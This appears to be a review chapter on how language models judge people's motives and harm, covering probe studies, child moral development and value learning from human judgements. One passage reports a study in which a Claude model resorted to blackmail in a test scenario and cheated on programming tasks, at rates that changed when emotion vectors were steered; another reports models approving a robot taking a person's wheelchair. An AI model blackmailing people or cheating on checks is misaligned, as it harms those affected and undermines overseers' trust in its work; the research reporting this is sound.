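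People and models rated Bauer's motives differently. People rated him no keener to help others when he reported than when he kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 points), while every model rated him keener, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected more hostility when he reported, by 0.66 points, but the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. The gap was widest when he went to the newspaper. In that case, people in the smaller human sample rated his wish to harm at 3.68 out of 6, and the models rated it between 1.32 and 2.63.

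Averaged over all versions, the models rated Bauer's wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.70 higher. They rated his self-interest 0.91 lower and his wish to harm 1.07 lower. People who saw more hostility in Bauer also thought worse of his character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

Bauer is fictional, so the models' judgments of his motives can't be checked against real ones. The study shows that the models were more charitable to him than people were, but it can't show that they were wrong. It also can't show why they were more charitable. Wu and Dreher list several possible reasons, including the training text, post-training, the prompt and the way models use rating scales.

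### Reading a motive inside the model

A model might give Bauer a low rating for malice either because it has little suspicion of him or because it suspects him but has learned in post-training not to accuse people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (November 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by examining the internals of the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 as it answered.

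An initial check confirmed that Gemma was as charitable as the other models. Four much stronger models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) were too. When Bauer reported, these four rated his wish to harm between 0.08 and 1.71 points lower than people did.

To build the probes, Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does it because he believes in following rules, because he worries about the dog, because he wants the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. They trained one probe for each motive to recognise the texts that stated it. They also prepared versions that denied the hostile motive, so that the probe for that motive couldn't succeed just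 by spotting hostile words.

A probe produces a score with no natural unit, so it can't be compared directly with a rating from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi solved this in the way one might compare thermometers marked in unknown units, by checking what each shows for ice and for boiling water. Texts that stated a motive served as one fixed point, and texts that stated its opposite as the other. They treated harming someone as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. Each measurement x then becomes

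reading = (x − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

A reading places the story about Bauer on a scale where 0 is the average for texts about duty and 1 is the average for texts about harm. A reading of 1 means that the model treats Bauer like someone whose motive the text states outright. Suppose the harm probe averages −4 on the duty texts and 6 on the harm texts, and scores −3 on the story. The probe's reading is (−3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.1. Suppose also that the model's ratings for harm average 1.2 on the duty texts and 3.7 on the harm texts, and that it rates Bauer at 1.2. The reading from the ratings is (1.2 − 1.2) / (3.7 − 1.2) = 0.

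The rating was also an average. The researchers weighted each digit from 1 to 6 by the probability Gemma assigned to it just before answering, so an 80% chance of "1" and a 20% chance of "2" makes a rating of 1.2. They applied the probe to the model's activity at the same point.

| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
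| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The ratings for the two unflattering motives didn't differ significantly from the internal readings, so they apparently weren't masking a strong suspicion of Bauer, though the figures for harm are consistent with a little suppression. The ratings for the two admirable motives were far higher than the internal readings. Gemma even rated Bauer's sense of duty above that of people described as acting from duty.

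Wu and Shi checked that the probes could detect malice. When they added a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When they gave Bauer only a reason for resentment, the reading rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The other probes were worse at detecting motives that a story only implied. A sentence about Bauer and Schmitt competing for the same job raised the rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The rivalry clearly affected Gemma's rating through something the probe didn't measure. The same could be true of concern for others, where a sentence about the patients moved the rating twice as much as the probe reading. Some of the apparent exaggeration of virtue may therefore be virtue that the probes missed, which makes the finding on virtue less firm than the finding on malice. Wu and Shi accept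 that a reading near zero rules out only one kind of signal.

The researchers also tested which motives would appear in Gemma's answers without being suggested. In the German project, 201 people had read a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan or Stephanie and explained in writing why the employee acted that way. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a wish appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added an equally long sentence about moving an armchair, the figure was 7% or less.

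A Claude model sorted all these answers without labels showing which came from people. Claude models are also charitable about Bauer, so it may have overlooked some hostility, but it agreed well with the original researchers' sorting of the human answers. Gemma can evidently attribute actions to spite, but it rarely does so unless the story supplies a reason. Similarly, the models in the previous section's listing task rarely mentioned feelings unless asked.

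Finally, Wu and Shi altered Gemma's internal activity, but no single adjustment made it rate Bauer as people did. They shifted the activity away from its pattern for texts about duty and toward its pattern for texts about harm. A shift of 0.88 times the average difference between the two patterns made Gemma's average rating of malice match people's. But it also raised Gemma's ratings of self-interest and further raised its already inflated ratings of concern for others. The rating of duty hardly moved until the shift was large, and then it fell sharply.

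### Text or post-training

Models seem to get their basic ability to track beliefs from pretraining. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages in which a character does or doesn't see somebody move an object. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference, and one of the best models was a base model. The study didn't include the strongest closed models, so the gap between models and people is weak evidence about the limits of learning from text.

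Trott and colleagues also found a pattern that models seem fully able to learn from text. People were more likely to name the wrong place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Models tended to do the same, and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" when the thought may be mistaken, and both people and models can learn this from reading.

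Post-training can change which things a model credits with a mind without changing its ability to reason about what others think. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, disabled the effect of safety training in three small models and compared their answers before and after. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of how much mind something has rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 1.6 for animals and 0.7 for humans, though the increase for humans was on the edge of significance. Their scores on theory of mind tests didn't change significantly. Before safety training was disabled, the models had credited animals with less of a mind than people do. A comparison of a base model with its post-trained version was consistent with these results, because post-training had made the internal pattern for crediting nonhuman things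 with minds more opposed to the pattern for safety.

Developers who only wanted to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious may also have made models more sceptical about animal minds. Training a model to be polite and fair could similarly make it interpret people's motives more generously, but the study didn't test motives, and its models' answers about humans barely changed.

To check whether post-training was responsible, Wu and Shi also asked the base version of Gemma about Dr Bauer. Its ratings were uninformative because it hardly used the scale. It rated people who openly wanted to harm someone only about half a point higher than people acting from duty, compared with more than two points in the post-trained version. The probe was more useful, and its readings for malice were no higher in the base model, so post-training doesn't seem to have weakened that signal. This is some evidence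 that the weak signal for malice comes from pretraining, but it relies on two layers of one model, and it doesn't show where the surplus of virtue comes from.

It would be surprising if a model learned from text to be charitable about people's intentions, since people write about murder far more than about ordinary things like breathing. One possible explanation is that writers who know of a grudge usually mention it, so a model trained on their stories could learn that when a text mentions no grudge, there probably isn't one. People who have worked in an office know that colleagues often have grudges nobody has told them about. If Gemma learned about grudges from stories, that would explain why a single sentence about resentment had such a large effect on it. But post-training that taught a model not to accuse anyone without evidence would lead to the same behavior.

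An easy test would help explain why Gemma's answers are charitable. Base models use rating scales poorly and are best at completing sentences, so researchers could have the base version of Gemma finish "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" a few thousand times. If it mentioned spite about as often as people do, post-training would be the likelier cause of the charity. If it mentioned spite as rarely as the post-trained version does, the cause would probably be the text it was trained on.

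To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to vary both the pretraining text and the post-training. They could pretrain two small models on the same text, but give one of them many additional accounts in which observers wonder about a colleague's motives without knowing of any grudge. They would then post-train two copies of each model. One copy would learn only to use a rating scale, from questions about topics such as weather and furniture, and the other would get the usual training in being helpful and harmless. The researchers would then ask all four copies the questions about Bauer and use probes to read their activity as they answered.

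If the text is why models attribute too little malice to people, the extra accounts should raise the internal readings whichever post-training a model gets. If post-training is why models attribute too much virtue, ratings of duty should exceed the internal readings only in the copies that had the usual post-training. The extra accounts might also raise suspicion only in the copies that learned just the rating scale. In that case, the model would have learned from the text to suspect people, and the usual post-training would have reversed that.

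## How models understand harm

Judging whether Teo harmed the dog, and how much he is to blame, requires a concept of harm as well as the knowledge that he mistook a mint for the dog's pill. Children develop this concept over years, through bumps, bites and seeing other people cry, as well as through conversation.

### What counts as harm

On a common definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been:

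harm = how well off they would have been without the act − how well off they are with it

By this definition, a surgeon's incision hurts but usually doesn't harm the patient, who would be worse off without the operation. A thief harms the victim even if the victim never notices the theft.

The definition has a problem when a second cause would have led to the same injury. Suppose Omar trips Lena in a school corridor and she grazes her knee. If he hadn't, Felix would have tripped her just as hard one step later. Lena is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so by the definition Omar didn't harm her, though almost anyone would say he did. Comparing Lena with how she was before the fall gives the right answer here, but it would also mean that a paramedic harms a dying patient if she can slow the patient's decline but not stop it.

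People can judge what Omar did without a definition of harm, and philosophers test their definitions against such judgements. Researchers can also test models by checking whether they judge cases as people do. But people also care whether Omar meant to trip Lena, and children take years to give intent as much weight as adults do.

### How children come to see hurting as wrong

Nucci and Turiel (1976) observed children aged three to five in preschools and rated 98 events in which someone broke a moral rule or a social convention. They concluded that a child who wrongs another can learn why the act is unjust directly from the victim's response. The girl who bit the boy holding the truck, for example, heard him scream before any adult explained anything.

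Turiel's test shows that by age four, most children can tell moral wrongs such as hitting from breaches of convention. Part of this ability appears earlier. In 1990 the psychologist Judith Smetana and a colleague reported that toddlers were more likely to say unprovoked hitting would be wrong both at home and in another day-care centre than to say this about failing to put toys away. This was the only distinction the toddlers made between the two kinds of wrong, but by about three and a half, children also distinguished them by how serious they were and whether they depended on a rule.

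These studies mostly concern clear cases. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) notes that the moral violations in them almost always involve an obvious victim. We also can't tell from the children's answers how much they learned from victims' tears and how much from adults' explanations, which a model could read.

As children get older, their moral judgments depend more on intention. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a boy who accidentally broke 15 cups and another who broke one while trying to sneak some jam. According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, children under six typically called the boy who broke 15 cups naughtier, while older children chose the boy sneaking jam. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) give a later age for the change, reporting that Piaget found that most children under about 10 judged by consequences.

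Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, found the same kind of shift between the ages of four and eight, as children come to condemn accidents less and failed attempts more. Cushman and colleagues argue that children's moral concepts themselves change, and that a better understanding of other minds and better self-control don't fully explain the shift. Even the older children gave intention more weight when judging how naughty someone was than when deciding on punishment, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study examines development of perception of morality* (2013) reports. Adults make a similar distinction. If two friends drive equally drunk, the one who kills a child can expect a much harsher sentence than the one who hits a tree.

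Young children may understand intentions better than these studies suggest. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* considers whether children miss an intention because the story mentions it too early or emphasizes the damage more, and whether they blame the clumsy boy for being careless.

A five-year-old who judges blame by how many cups were broken has already been hurt many times, by accident and on purpose, so being hurt evidently isn't enough to produce an adult's view of accidents. Some of the child's later understanding could depend on hearing people argue about excuses and blame, and text contains many such arguments.

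### Whether babies prefer helpers

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported signs of moral judgement in babies of six and ten months. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the second and third shapes, nearly all the babies reached for the one that had helped.

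ManyBabies, an international group of infant researchers, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and did not find the preference. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, find this result hard to interpret because every laboratory used the same method. The babies may have had no preference, or the hill scene may have failed to reveal one. The COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected the results.

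Hamlin has since found some support for the original claim with a different scene, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, report that 11-month-olds looked more at the helper. But when puppets acted out of character once, the results were mixed if that act came after four consistent ones, and the babies showed no preference if it came first. Woo and colleagues also point out that there is still an overall preference for helpful characters when the published studies are pooled, including the failed replications.

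Babies might prefer helping to hindering almost from birth. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies pairs of videos. The babies looked longer at approaching than at avoiding, and longer at helping than at hindering, but only when the scenes were social. The study included 90 newborns in total, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*.

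If that finding holds up, people build their concept of harm from an evolved starting point as well as from experience, and a language model lacks both. However, McMillan and colleagues caution that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, so a newborn who looks longer at helping may not approve of it. The evidence from preschoolers is much firmer because they can answer questions.

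### Accidents, attempts and side effects

A mature concept of harm has to separate accidents from failed attempts to cause harm. It is an accident if Teo gives his dog something he believes is medicine and it falls ill, and a failed attempt if he gives it something he believes is poison and it stays well. A learner who judged only by outcomes would blame him more for the accident, whereas most adults would blame him more for the attempt.

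Models can usually follow beliefs and motives that a story makes explicit, which gives them much of what they need to tell these cases apart. But that doesn't show how much weight a model gives to intention when the intention is good and the outcome bad, or the reverse. To measure that, researchers could write the same story in four versions, with a good or bad intention and a good or bad outcome, and compare how much each change affects ratings from people and from models.

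A harder case is harm that someone foresees but doesn't aim at. People tend to call a bad side effect intentional and a good one unintentional, even when whoever caused it didn't care about it either way. This is the *Knobe effect*, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for it in base models and their post-trained versions. In one scenario, Bill knows that a gadget will kill babies but doesn't care, and he releases it to meet a deadline. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths.

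The researchers used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with beneficial ones, and collected 283 answers from each model to each. They measured the effect as

gap = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for beneficial ones

| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
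| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their ratings had a gap of 3.15. Post-trained models therefore reproduce a quirk of human judgement that few people would think to state as a rule, and the largest model exaggerates it.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that post-training causes the effect, perhaps by strengthening an asymmetry latent in the base model. The small gaps in the base models are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because these older models, like the base version of Gemma 4, may hardly have used the rating scale. Their averages all fell between 3.5 and 5.6. Asking them about clear accidents and clear assaults would show whether their ratings meant anything.

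The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models, which process text in layers. In the post-trained versions, harmful and beneficial scenarios produced clearly different activity in the middle and later layers, while in the base versions they did not. The researchers then ran each scenario through the base model up to a chosen layer and passed the activity to the post-trained model to finish. Switching at the best layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama 8B and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma 9B.

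The activity at any layer depends on all the layers before it, so the swap replaced the first part of the post-trained model. The result therefore doesn't mean that a single layer contains the bias. The swap also lowered average scores on four general tests by at most 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral lost about 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

### Inaction and context

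By the definition of harm above, someone who stands still while a stranger drowns harms nobody, because the stranger would have drowned anyway. Many people judge harmful actions more severely than failures to act that have equally bad results. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that this preference for inaction is stronger in chatbots than in people.

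Unlike the people, most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice on the same dilemma could change depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. Comparisons with models that had not gone through the same post-training suggested that chatbot post-training caused both tendencies.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. In one of them, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. Nineteen of the models usually kept to the rule. The same preference for inaction could explain some of this result, since keeping the rule in this dilemma also means doing nothing.

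Sauter and Schirmer then changed the descriptions in three ways. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Involving family had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and an explicit benefit (8.3). For models, on average, an explicit benefit had the largest effect and involving family the smallest.

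Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that responded most to suffering and relationships, so a model can evidently learn this pattern of judgement without lived experience. Its absence in other models is roughly what one would expect if people's judgements draw on feelings that models lack, but it may instead come from how their developers trained them.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't always react to the changes as people did. A model based on Mistral agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 65%, but the Mistral model's reactions to suffering were closer to people's (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). A test that uses only one version of each dilemma could therefore miss an important difference in how models judge harm.

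### Danger in the physical world

Models that direct robots need to recognise harm in plans as well as in stories. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues had language models plan tasks for a simulated household robot, and the most cautious system refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks. Those models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The result also doesn't show that the models lacked information about the dangers. A model might correctly explain why a pan of oil shouldn't be left on a lit stove and still produce a plan that leaves it there, much as the models asked about abstract nouns had information about feelings but seldom listed them.

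In *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues reported that models approved of a robot taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on such aids have compared losing one to having a leg broken. Someone who doesn't need a cane may see taking it away as just moving an object. But people who depend on one can explain the harm in a sentence, so the models' mistake doesn't prove that understanding it requires personal experience. The models may have read too few such explanations, or failed to apply them.

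### Emotion inside a model

Research at Anthropic gives good evidence that Claude's concepts of fear and distress affect what it does, which accurate judgments about harm wouldn't show on their own. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that accompanies that emotion.

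The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user says that Tylenol has taken away all their pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the vector for "terrified" became stronger in the model's later layers. The user sounded just as happy at both doses, so the model's concept of this kind of harm must have been detailed enough to connect the number with what the drug does to a body.

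Sofroniew and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the vectors while the model worked. They used a blackmail test like the one described earlier, with an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version was too likely to recognise the test. The model resorted to blackmail:

- 22% of the time without any change
- 72% of the time with "desperate" strengthened, and 66% with "calm" weakened
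- never with "desperate" weakened or "calm" strengthened

The vectors affected cheating too. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly weakened and about 70% when it was strongly strengthened. Strengthening "sad" reduced blackmail, as did strengthening "happy", so unpleasant emotions didn't always make the model's conduct worse. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail and led the model to express fewer moral doubts.

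The emotion concepts in these experiments therefore affect the model's behavior, but the results don't show that its concept of someone else's suffering restrains it. The desperation that led to blackmail was the AI character's, not the victim's. In one version of the test, the executive whom the AI can blackmail begs a colleague to keep his affair private. A model could understand his fear perfectly and use it as leverage.

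A further experiment could test whether another person's distress restrains the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses nearly unrelated patterns to represent the current speaker's emotions and the other person's. Researchers could strengthen only the pattern for the other person's distress while the model decides what to do. If the model then blackmailed less often, the victim's suffering would be acting as a reason not to cause it.

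Sofroniew and colleagues caution that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. The same vectors represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in stories. They mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A model also has no racing heart or stress hormones. The researchers leave open whether a language model could have experiences of some other kind. They think Claude learned most of these representations in pretraining, by predicting what people and characters would do. If so, text alone was enough to teach it concepts of emotion that influence its behaviour.

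### Mistakes, opinions and never having been hurt

A model and a person can disagree about a harmful act even when the model understands harm. If the model fails to predict that taking someone's cane leaves them stranded, it is wrong about what happens to the victim. If its advice changes when the same question is reworded, it is inconsistent, and a moral opinion wouldn't explain the change. But if it correctly predicts what will happen to everyone and its answer is still that a parent shouldn't break the law to save a child, the disagreement is a moral one that people also have with each other.

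The Knobe effect is harder to classify. Some philosophers think people who call Bill's side effect intentional are letting their disapproval distort their judgement. Others think these people are using the word correctly, because its meaning is partly moral. A model without the effect would differ from most people but might not be wrong.

In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) tested four models using everyday conflicts in which no verdict had received more than 60% of people's votes. None of the models refused to discuss the conflicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an outright verdict about 65% of the time. Scoring those verdicts against the majority's would mostly measure whose side the model took. To test a model's concept of harm, researchers should first ask it who ended up worse off, in what way, and what each person knew, and only then who was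 wrong.

If a model makes a clear mistake about harm, we still can't conclude that it did so because it has never been hurt. People born unable to feel pain offer a better clue about which mistakes to look for. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that such people judged pain from facial expressions about as well as others did, but tended to underestimate it when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody visibly reacted. Growing up among people who talked about pain had not fully replaced feeling it.

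Researchers could give models a similar test. They would describe injuries without mentioning any reaction, and ask how much each would hurt and for how long. They would pair injuries that are about equally dangerous and written about equally often, but not equally painful, perhaps a paper cut and a painless scratch of the same depth. For comparison, the test would include harms that nobody needs to feel to understand, such as a broken contract.

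If models did well on the contracts but kept underestimating the more painful injuries, even with more text about other injuries, that would be good evidence that never having been hurt makes a difference. The evidence would be stronger if people born unable to feel pain made the same mistakes. If models did as well as people who can feel pain, including on injuries nobody had written about, then a learner could know how much something hurts without ever having been hurt.

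## What mismatched concepts do to value learning

A machine that learns values from people's judgements can only explain those judgements with the concepts it has. If people care about a distinction that the machine can't represent, it will attribute their judgements to something else and may then get new cases wrong.

### From judgements to weights

In a common approach, the learner describes each case by a list of *features*, numbers that record things such as whether anyone got hurt. It then looks for *weights*, one for each feature, that reproduce what people say:

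value(case) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

If people score the cases, the learner picks the weights that bring its own scores closest to theirs. If people choose between two cases, it needs an assumption about how choices depend on values. A standard one is

P(choose A over B) = e^value(A) / (e^value(A) + e^value(B))

By this formula, people choose an option worth 1 point more than the alternative about 73% of the time. The learner looks for weights that make the observed choices probable. *Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to behaviour by working out which values would make a person's actions sensible.

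The models that score answers in post-training often have this form too. A pretrained language model turns each answer into thousands of numbers, and a final layer adds them up into a score using learned weights. These numbers are features the model learned, mostly in pretraining, so the text it learned from affects which values it can learn easily.

### A learner with no concept of malice

Suppose people take 3 points off an act if it harms someone, and another 4 if the harm was intended. A learner has a feature for harm but none for intent. It trains only on deliberate harms, which people score at −7, and harmless acts, which they score at 0. It gives harm a weight of −7, which fits every example.

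| Case | Harm | Malice | People's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 1 | 1 | −7 | −7 |
| Harmless act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

People think a failed attempt to hurt someone is worse than hurting someone by accident, but the learner ranks them the other way round. Given two cooks to hire, it would pick one who once put poison in a soup that nobody ate over one who once accidentally spilled hot soup on a guest.

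Training on a million more examples of deliberate harms and harmless acts would still give a weight of −7. The learner makes no errors on this kind of data, so training gives no sign that the weight is wrong, and more of the same data only increases the learner's confidence in it.

Adding a malice feature isn't enough either, because any two weights that sum to −7 fit the data. A learner that favors small weights would set both to −3.5 and score the accident and the failed attempt as equally bad. Adding accidents without the feature also isn't enough, because the data would then contain cases that look identical to the learner but that people scored differently, some at −7 and others at −3. With equal numbers of each, the learner's best compromise would be −5, which is wrong for both, and it would still score the failed attempt at 0. But the persistent errors would at least be a sign that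 something is missing.

If the learner has both the feature and a single example of an accident, it scores the failed attempt correctly without having seen one. The accident shows that harm is worth −3, so malice must be worth −4. This assumes that people add the two penalties together. If they don't, the learner also needs examples of failed attempts.

A weak feature is a milder problem than a missing one. Suppose malice registers at a tenth of the strength of harm. A learner that prefers small weights, trained on the original data, would score the accident at about −6.9 and the failed attempt at about −0.07, almost as badly as if the feature were missing. But once it has enough examples of accidents, it can compensate by giving malice a weight of −40.

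### Asking about the right cases

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same mistake in a robot. A person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

A learner that tracks its own uncertainty may still miss this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such learners usually work out which of their hypotheses is right without considering that all of them may be wrong. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) proposes letting people teach a robot the missing feature before it updates its weights.

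Sometimes the learner has the feature, but its data doesn't show how much the feature matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. In the paper's model, a person's movements depend on each feature's weight, meaning how much they care about it, multiplied by the attention they give it. If the attention is zero, the robot can't learn the weight from the movements.

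Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two possible movements that differ in the uncertain features and asks which they prefer. In simulations with few questions, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%.

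A learner with a malice feature could do something similar by having people compare an accident with a failed attempt. If they judged the failed attempt worse, the learner could infer that malice accounts for more than half of the 7 points. This requires the learner to have the feature already, because without it the learner would have no basis for selecting that comparison.

### Misreading people who see less

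A learner can also go wrong by having a concept that the person isn't using. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine someone standing in a bike lane without realising it is one. An observer who assumes the person knows it's a bike lane could conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

In a longer example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will infer that she prefers fast food.

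Rane and colleagues propose inferring a person's values and their picture of the situation together:

P(values, picture | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, picture) × P(values, picture)

One test of this used simulated people moving through simple mazes, where some blocks had gaps that only some people noticed. In the hardest case, the person preferred a pink goal but hadn't noticed the gaps. Pink was reachable without a gap in only one of three mazes, so the person went to a yellow goal in the other two. A program that inferred only values assigned a high probability to the person preferring yellow. When a program also considered whether the person had noticed the gaps, it correctly inferred a preference for pink.

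The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with at least 98% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the program that considered both and 0.76 with the other program. Four cases are too few for these correlations to mean much, but the hardest case clearly separates the two programs.

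Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a learner can do if it wrongly assumes that a person sees the situation as it really is:

loss ≤ γ / (1 − γ)² × largest reward × largest mismatch

The mismatch is between how the person thinks actions work and how they really work. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The first factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could lead to very large losses for a system that plans far ahead. These figures describe the worst case and don't predict typical losses.

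*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. The maze experiment supports a weaker claim, because the successful program had to represent the person's picture of the maze but didn't have to adopt it. Its own model of the maze included the gaps, and it allowed for the possibility that the person didn't know about them. Similarly, a machine can work out that Teo gave the dog a mint because he thought it was a pill, while still classifying it as a mint.

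### Learning from similar cases

A learner can also generalise by judging how similar cases are, without listing their features. Mathematically, the two methods are closely related, because features determine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = feature₁(a) × feature₁(b) + feature₂(a) × feature₂(b) + …

To the learner with no concept of malice, accidents and deliberate harms look identical, so it treats them alike.

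In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether learners do better when their similarity judgements are more like people's. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay for a taxi ride. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, compassion and honesty, with 20 people per quality. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from 20 language models, and the correlations between these and people's judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

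The researchers gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program that couldn't change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of 10 actions drawn from a set of 25 and learned roughly how people had scored it. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had scored it below 50.

When choosing among the new actions, programs with more human-like similarity judgements got higher morality scores (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). Results for nine of the ten qualities followed the same pattern. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends on who performs the action.

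The evidence is mixed on whether these programs also learned more safely. While learning, the more human-like programs got higher average scores on all ten qualities. But on four of them, including morality, they tended to make bad choices slightly more often. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions that scored just under 50 and far fewer that scored near 0. Whether that is safer depends on how much worse a severe harm is than a minor one.

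The difference was much larger in a control experiment. A program that used people's similarity judgements made about 38 bad choices while learning morality, compared with about 594 for a program that measured similarity by the length of the descriptions.

Better language models might have helped for reasons unrelated to being human-like. To check, the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarity judgements towards people's, and performance improved for every model. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, their similarity judgements already contain some of the moral information the program is supposed to learn.

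Nine chatbots also did the task directly, and most averaged less than one bad choice. Human-like similarity judgements were still linked to morality scores, but very weakly, at 0.10. The chatbots had little room to improve, so this task can't show how much mismatched concepts matter in more capable systems.

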